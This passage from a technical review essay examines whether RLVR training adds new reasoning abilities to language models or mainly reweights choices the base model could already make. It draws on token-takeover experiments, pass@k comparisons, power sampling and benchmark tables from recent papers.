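| DAPO | 33.61% | 18.75% | 75.08% | 42.48% (± 1.35) |
| More weight on changed tokens | 36.74% | 20.00% | 78.40% | 45.05% (± 0.79) |
| Less weight on changed tokens | 35.90% | 19.90% | 78.97% | 44.92% (± 0.05) |

The team say the results support the idea that targeted tokens drive the improvement. But the two settings do opposite things to the same tokens and end up 0.13 points apart, so the improvement can't come from emphasising the right tokens. Nor does the overall size of the updates explain it, since one setting increases the total weight and the other reduces it. Chance may account for some of the improvement, because each setting had only three runs. The baseline probably wasn't unusually low, though, since Huang and colleagues got 42.12% for DAPO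 with the same model and tests.

The experiment also tests the takeover results only indirectly, because its KL measures the change since the last update, not the distance from the base model. A token whose probabilities changed a lot early in training and then settled would count as unchanged.

Huang and colleagues weighted tokens by probability instead. They multiplied each advantage by 1 + α(1 − p), which favours unlikely tokens, and compared this with an existing method that favours likely ones. These are averages over the same three tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

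| Training | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.12% | 57.86% |
| More weight on unlikely tokens | 43.75% | 62.33% |
| More weight on likely tokens | 43.11% | 53.63% |

Both methods again beat the baseline on accuracy, but by no more than about the run-to-run spread that the Qwen Pilot Team found. The two methods differ more clearly on pass@16, though the weights may not be the only cause, because the method favouring likely tokens also used a tighter limit on each update (24% instead of 28%), which reduces exploration. On Qwen3-8B-Base, favouring unlikely tokens raised accuracy from 44.26% to 46.78% and pass@16 from 69.19% to 72.52%.

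Removing unlikely tokens had a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues trained the 7B model on answers generated with top-p truncation, which excludes the least likely tokens. Even a mild setting of p = 0.95 lowered the final accuracy substantially, and stricter settings lowered it further. Training evidently requires sampling unlikely tokens, but this doesn't show that giving them extra weight helps much.

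### Unlikely tokens and uncertain positions

The unlikely tokens that Huang and colleagues emphasise aren't always the high-entropy tokens that Wang and colleagues select. The two properties usually go together, as *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) finds for Qwen2.5 models, but a model can be confident about the next token and still sample an unlikely one. If it writes "but" in such a position after giving it a probability of only 2%, Wang and colleagues' method would normally ignore the token, while Huang and colleagues' method would give it nearly the largest possible weight.

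The tokens with the lowest probability can differ greatly from those with the highest entropy. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares the most extreme 1% of each. The low-probability group often contains words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps", while the high-entropy group consists mostly of mathematical terms like "sqrt" and formatting such as line breaks. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found words like "wait" and "however" among those with the highest entropy. They averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each word, which may explain part of the disagreement.

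### Going beyond the trained model

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the changes made by RLVR can be exaggerated without further training. Their method, *extrapolation*, starts from the trained model's distribution r(x) and moves it further away from the base model's distribution b(x):

log p(x) = (1 + γ) · log r(x) − γ · log b(x) + constant

Suppose training raised "but" from 30% to 60% and lowered "so" from 70% to 40%. With γ = 0.1, "but" rises a little further, to 63%. The researchers did this only at positions chosen by their signed test, which selects tokens that training made less likely. The base model wrote the rest. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

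| Trained model | Takeovers by the trained model | Trained model alone | Takeovers with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | 43.33% | 46.15% | 47.50% |
| DAPO-32B | 51.67% | 52.50% | 55.42% |
| UniReason-14B | 54.06% | 54.58% | 55.83% |

Extrapolation also helped when the DAPO model wrote the rest of the answer. Replacing 1.8% of tokens raised its accuracy from 52.50% to 53.96%, and replacing 5.2% raised it to 55.31%, but replacing 20% raised it no further (55.10%). So most of the benefit came from the tokens that training had made much less likely.

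The improvements are small for a test with 30 problems, although they appear in all three pairs. Extrapolation often makes the favoured token more likely, so the benefit might come from less random sampling. But when Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at high-entropy positions in Qwen3-8B's answers, accuracy on AIME fell, which counts against that explanation. A more direct check would be to lower the temperature at the positions Huang and colleagues selected, using their models.

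## Does recovery show that the base model already had the capability?

When a base model solves a problem after a second model has inserted a few tokens, it is tempting to conclude that the base model could do it all along. That can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. In the earlier counting problem about multiples of 2 or of 5, the base model went wrong after "so" and right after "but":

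| Claim | In the example | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: the base model can carry out the steps once something points it in the right direction | After "but", it subtracts the 10 numbers that are in both lists | Forward takeovers |
| Sampling: without help, it finds the solution in some attempts | It sometimes writes "but" by itself | Pass@k |
| Choice: its network already computes which direction is right | Its hidden states register the overlap, and this could make "but" more likely | Studies of hidden states, and sampling methods that use only the base model |

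A forward takeover tests the execution claim. The claim mostly holds for models of the same size that differ only by RLVR, since the base model writes more than 90% of the tokens and the combined output still solves most of the problems that the trained model would solve. The claim is modest, though, because in the runs by Zhang and colleagues a takeover came about every 25 tokens, so the base model seldom had to write for long on its own.

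Recovery is not evidence for the other two claims. With help from Qwen3-8B, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved AIME 2024 problems in about a third of its attempts. If this recovery meant that the small model already had the capability, the small model would have had much of the ability of a model thirteen times its size.

### The case for selection

Akgül and colleagues argue that RLVR selects among things the base model can already do and doesn't add capabilities. *Sparse but Critical* similarly describes the better solutions as accessible to the base model and unlocked by a few edits.

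For RLVR pairs, there is a good case that the base model already had the capability. The trained model's preferred token is nearly always among the base model's top few choices, so the gain rarely depends on tokens to which the base model gives very low probability. The base model also writes most of the solution, including most of the calculations. Zhang and colleagues find that the base model's confidence can even be used to rank positions by how much training changes the predictions there.

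A further argument comes from whole answers. In the large run by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's pass@4 is 20.8%, slightly higher than the trained model's pass@1 of 19.8%. Someone who knew the right answers could therefore match the trained model's average score by picking the best of four ordinary base-model answers, a choice that takes only two bits of information.

But picking from a shortlist requires knowing which answer is right. A club chess player may have the best move on a shortlist of three most of the time and still lose to a grandmaster, because choosing from the shortlist is a large part of the skill. A token's high rank in the base model's predictions shows only that it was on the shortlist.

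Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" whenever that word was among its five most likely tokens. Accuracy on AIME fell from 10.00% to 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" often, so the base model's problem was that it couldn't tell when to use the word.

A model may also have to learn how to combine steps it already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments by Yuan and colleagues that separate having simple skills from being able to combine them. In these experiments, reinforcement learning helped models learn combinations they hadn't seen and apply them in new settings. If a takeover run paired one of these trained models with its base model, the base model might perform every step correctly even though it couldn't have combined them on its own.

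### What the trained model works out for itself

By the time the trained model writes "but", it may have already detected that the two lists overlap, and perhaps that the count should be 60, whereas the base model receives only the word.

A takeover therefore shows where the two models' outputs differ, but not which part of the network causes the difference. Perhaps both networks detect the overlap, and training only strengthened the link between detecting it and writing "but". Or perhaps training added the ability to detect it. The takeover would give the same result in both cases, because the trained model would write the same token.

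Studies of models' internals give some evidence for the first possibility. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution and doesn't reshape the internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits the earlier steering result, in which a base model's hidden states contained a signal that only the distilled model used. But noticing an arithmetic error is easier than choosing a method, so the finding may not extend to choosing methods. On the other side, Akgül and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning seems to create new mechanisms, since it acts through a small number of attention heads that emerge during training.

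The inserted tokens do more than give directions. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 9,099 replacements that changed the text of 38 successful answers. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were opening or pause words such as "Wait" or the start of a word like "Re-check". But 202 were numbers, about five per answer. In some cases, the trained model did part of the mathematics itself by replacing a value that violated a condition stated earlier in the problem.

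### How unlikely is the trained model's path?

A rough calculation seems to count strongly against the sampling claim. In the SimpleRL run on AIME 2024, changing 38 tokens per answer was enough to reach the trained model's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.3 at the point where it was needed. The chance of sampling all 38 would be 0.3³⁸, or about 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take more than 2,000 years on average.

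In principle, the trained model could also encode the answer in its choice of inserted tokens. A choice among five equally likely options carries 2.3 bits, so 38 such choices can carry up to 88 bits, while an AIME answer takes fewer than 10.

The first calculation covers only one path, but many others also succeed. The base model gets 8% of its attempts right without help, which would be impossible if the only path to a correct answer had a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Nearly every long text is this improbable. If the trained model gave each of the same 38 tokens a probability of 0.6, its chance of writing them all would be about 4 in a billion, yet it solves a quarter of the problems.

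What matters is how many of the choices have to go right before the answer does:

| Choices that must all go right (probability 0.3 each) | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 37 |
| 5 | 1 in 412 |
| 10 | 1 in 169,000 |
| 38 | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹ |

A base model would succeed within a few dozen attempts if a problem had three necessary choices, but almost never in a test of practical size if it had ten. We can't tell from the takeover results which row applies, and it probably varies from problem to problem.

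The 88 bits need a similar caveat, since they are an upper limit on what the tokens could carry, and most of the choices concern wording. A hidden message is unlikely, as it is with steering. The calculation shows only that the small number of tokens doesn't rule out outside help.

### What the base model finds by itself

The direct test is to let the base model try many times. The number of attempts, k, has to be specified, because a language model gives every token some probability and could eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would succeed if k were astronomically large. They used values of k up to about 1,000.

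Their tests include SimpleRL and DAPO versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the main takeover experiments. DAPO led the base model by nearly 30 percentage points at small k, but the base model overtook it as k increased. This is good evidence that, for many of these problems, the base model's chance of sampling the right path is far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

Guessing is a serious problem for such tests, particularly on AIME. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would score 12% on pass@128, 64% on pass@1024 and 99.97% on pass@8192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to guess the right number.

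To check whether rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. On seven AIME 2024 problems, the base model succeeded, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Excluding one unclear case, it produced at least one correct derivation for five of the other six. The trained model's figure was four of six. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the base models caught up with the trained ones there too. So guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern, although six problems is a small sample.

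Yue and colleagues' other argument is weaker. They measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. For two AIME problems, answers from a 7-billion-parameter trained model had perplexities as low as those of the base model's more typical answers. They conclude that the base model is likely to produce such answers.

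However, an average over all tokens can hide a few unlikely ones. Suppose that in an answer of 1,000 tokens, 962 have a probability of 0.98 and 38 have a probability of 0.3. The perplexity is 1.07. If the probability of those 38 tokens drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.21. Since RLVR changes few positions, perplexity is a poor way to find out whether the base model would have produced the important tokens.

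### Problems gained and lost

Average pass@k scores don't show whether two models solve the same problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared them question by question, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts each. OLMo-2 had 256 attempts and only mathematics questions:

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
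|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL is the most interesting case because its developers trained the model for unusually long and presented the method as a way to expand what a model can solve. After training, the model could solve 48 new questions but could no longer solve 175 others. The gains are real on some tasks, such as the puzzle BoxNet, where ProRL still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

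Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a question once in k attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, so two batches of k attempts from the same model would often differ in whether they include a correct answer. This noise should add roughly equally to gains and losses, so the excess of losses is more reliable than either count alone.

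The AIME comparison in the same study is less informative. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solves 93.3% of the 2024 problems and an earlier version of ProRL solves 83.3%, but random guessing with as many attempts would beat both. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false positives matter with so many attempts, and that their checks may accept a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning.

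ProRL's starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here. The comparison tests what reinforcement learning adds after distillation, which may affect the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished pretraining checkpoint and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent.

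*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training loses solutions on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training samples a limited number of attempts at each problem, so the model may settle on a wrong approach before it finds a correct one.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, find a matching loss of variety. They sampled 256 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and grouped answers with similar text. RLVR cut the average number of distinct wrong solutions from 88.2 to 46.1, but it also cut the number of distinct correct solutions from 4.4 to 3.3. Distillation raised the number of distinct correct solutions to 22.2. Their measure compares strings of characters, so part of the increase may come from more varied wording.

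### Evidence that training extends the base model's reach

Not every test favours the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. Its pass@1024 fell on AIME 2024, consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. On BoxNet, however, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% and pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. BoxNet is also one of the tasks on which ProRL kept its lead. The direction of the change can also depend on the training data, since adding programming problems reversed it on a programming test.

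Cheng and colleagues then had a language model identify the strategy behind each answer to 240 questions, with 16 answers per model to each question. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the base model never used in its 16 answers. On one programming question, the base model compared pairs directly every time, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method.

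Sixteen answers can't show that the base model never uses a strategy. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will include it. A second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and comparing the two batches would show how much of the 12.7% is due to chance.

Their theoretical result is more relevant here. They assume that a model answers by picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Under this assumption, they prove that changing only the probabilities of existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in 500 only by making an existing strategy more likely. Pass@1024 on that problem rises from 19% to 87%. A rise in pass@k therefore does not prove that the model learned a new strategy.

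A fall in pass@k after training doesn't prove that the model gained no new capability, since gains on some problems can be hidden by losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. Part of this is a selection effect. Even without training, a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256. In a second experiment that avoids this effect, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

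*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example with Qwen3-4B-Base. A modified training objective produced a model that solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base model or a conventionally trained version could solve, plus others. Its answers also had high perplexity under the base model. High perplexity is harder to explain away than low perplexity because it means that many tokens were unlikely or some were extremely unlikely, but it may also reflect an unfamiliar style.

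How much training can add probably depends on how often successes occur during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches this conclusion from experiments with simple games, in which the model had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. The result depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. In realistic training, that number can be large even for rare actions. Cheng and colleagues' run used about 100,000 groups of 16 answers. If a useful move turned up once in 1,000 answers, about 1,600 groups would contain it, and training could make it common. A test of the base model with 16 attempts per problem would usually miss the move, so it would look new after training.

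*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, which counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finishes all eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. This excludes gains from finishing within the length limit, but it can still count existing abilities as new, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Even so, the paper finds that training mostly makes the model more reliable and more likely to finish, and rarely enables it to solve new problems.

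The takeover runs don't settle whether the base model already had the capability. In the large run by Zhang and colleagues, the mixture scored 5.9 points higher than the base model on pass@256, but the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. The researchers say their findings don't establish that training creates paths unavailable to the base model.

### Can the base model choose well without help?

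A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts may have no way to identify the correct attempt. The choice claim requires something in the model that favours it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested whether the base model's own probabilities favour correct attempts.

Their method, *power sampling*, favours answers that are probable as a whole. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and samples in proportion to the result. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose "so" leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 40%, and "but" leads to two continuations with 30% each:

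| Method | Chance of starting with "so" | Chance of starting with "but" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling (power of 4) | 61% | 39% |

Low temperature favours "but" because it is the likelier next token. Power sampling favours "so" because it leads to the most probable complete text.

Nobody can list all complete answers, so Karan and Du approximate the method. They write part of an answer, pick a random point, rewrite everything after it, and decide whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two. They repeat this ten times for every 192 tokens. On MATH500, it takes nearly nine times as many generated tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA) as further tests:

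| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling closes 87% of the gap between the base model and the trained model without training or a second model. Low temperature alone closes 67%, so much of the gap comes from the base model sampling poor tokens that weren't its most probable choices. The additional 20 percentage points from power sampling are better evidence for the choice claim, because they come from comparing whole continuations.

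Power sampling also seems to act at the same kind of position as takeovers. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it departs from ordinary sampling mainly at a small, clustered set of high-entropy positions. Concentrating the rewriting at those positions made the method up to 12.6 times faster and gave 75.8% on MATH500 with the same model.

Power sampling does much worse on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already avoids many poor tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain in their three pairs. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% without it. On AIME 2025, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling (13.8% against 9.6%), but about the same as always taking the most likely token (13.3%). Takeovers at about 4% of positions recovered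 nearly all of the RLVR gain on the same problems.

This could mean that the base model's probabilities don't contain the information needed to choose well on hard problems. But the approximation may also have failed on long answers. The share of answers without a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that searches for probable text can easily get stuck in it. The choice claim has decent support on ordinary mathematics problems but very little on competition problems, which most of the takeover experiments used.

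### How far the results reach

Nearly all takeover experiments use mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The pass@k evidence covers more kinds of tasks, and the results may differ for those with many steps of interaction. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and found that it did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. The starting model might still catch up with more attempts, since base models in mathematics needed hundreds or thousands. But a search agent gets new information after every query, so a different word early on could change what it reads as well as what it writes.

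Takeovers also need both models' next-token distributions, so outside researchers can run them only on models with openly available weights. The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters. Pass@k has been measured on at least one much larger model, a trillion-parameter model that *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked during reinforcement learning. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this to mean that training first uncovers abilities that were dormant after pretraining and then makes the model use them more reliably. If that pattern is common, takeover studies of an early checkpoint and of the final model could support different conclusions about the same training run.

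Finally, takeovers can only test reasoning that a model writes down. If a model works out the answer internally and writes only the result, a takeover can insert only that result, and the base model's accuracy would rise because it copied the answer. If a model writes a short outline and does the rest internally, a few takeovers might recover most of the gain, but each inserted token could depend on far more unwritten reasoning than the "but" in the counting problem.
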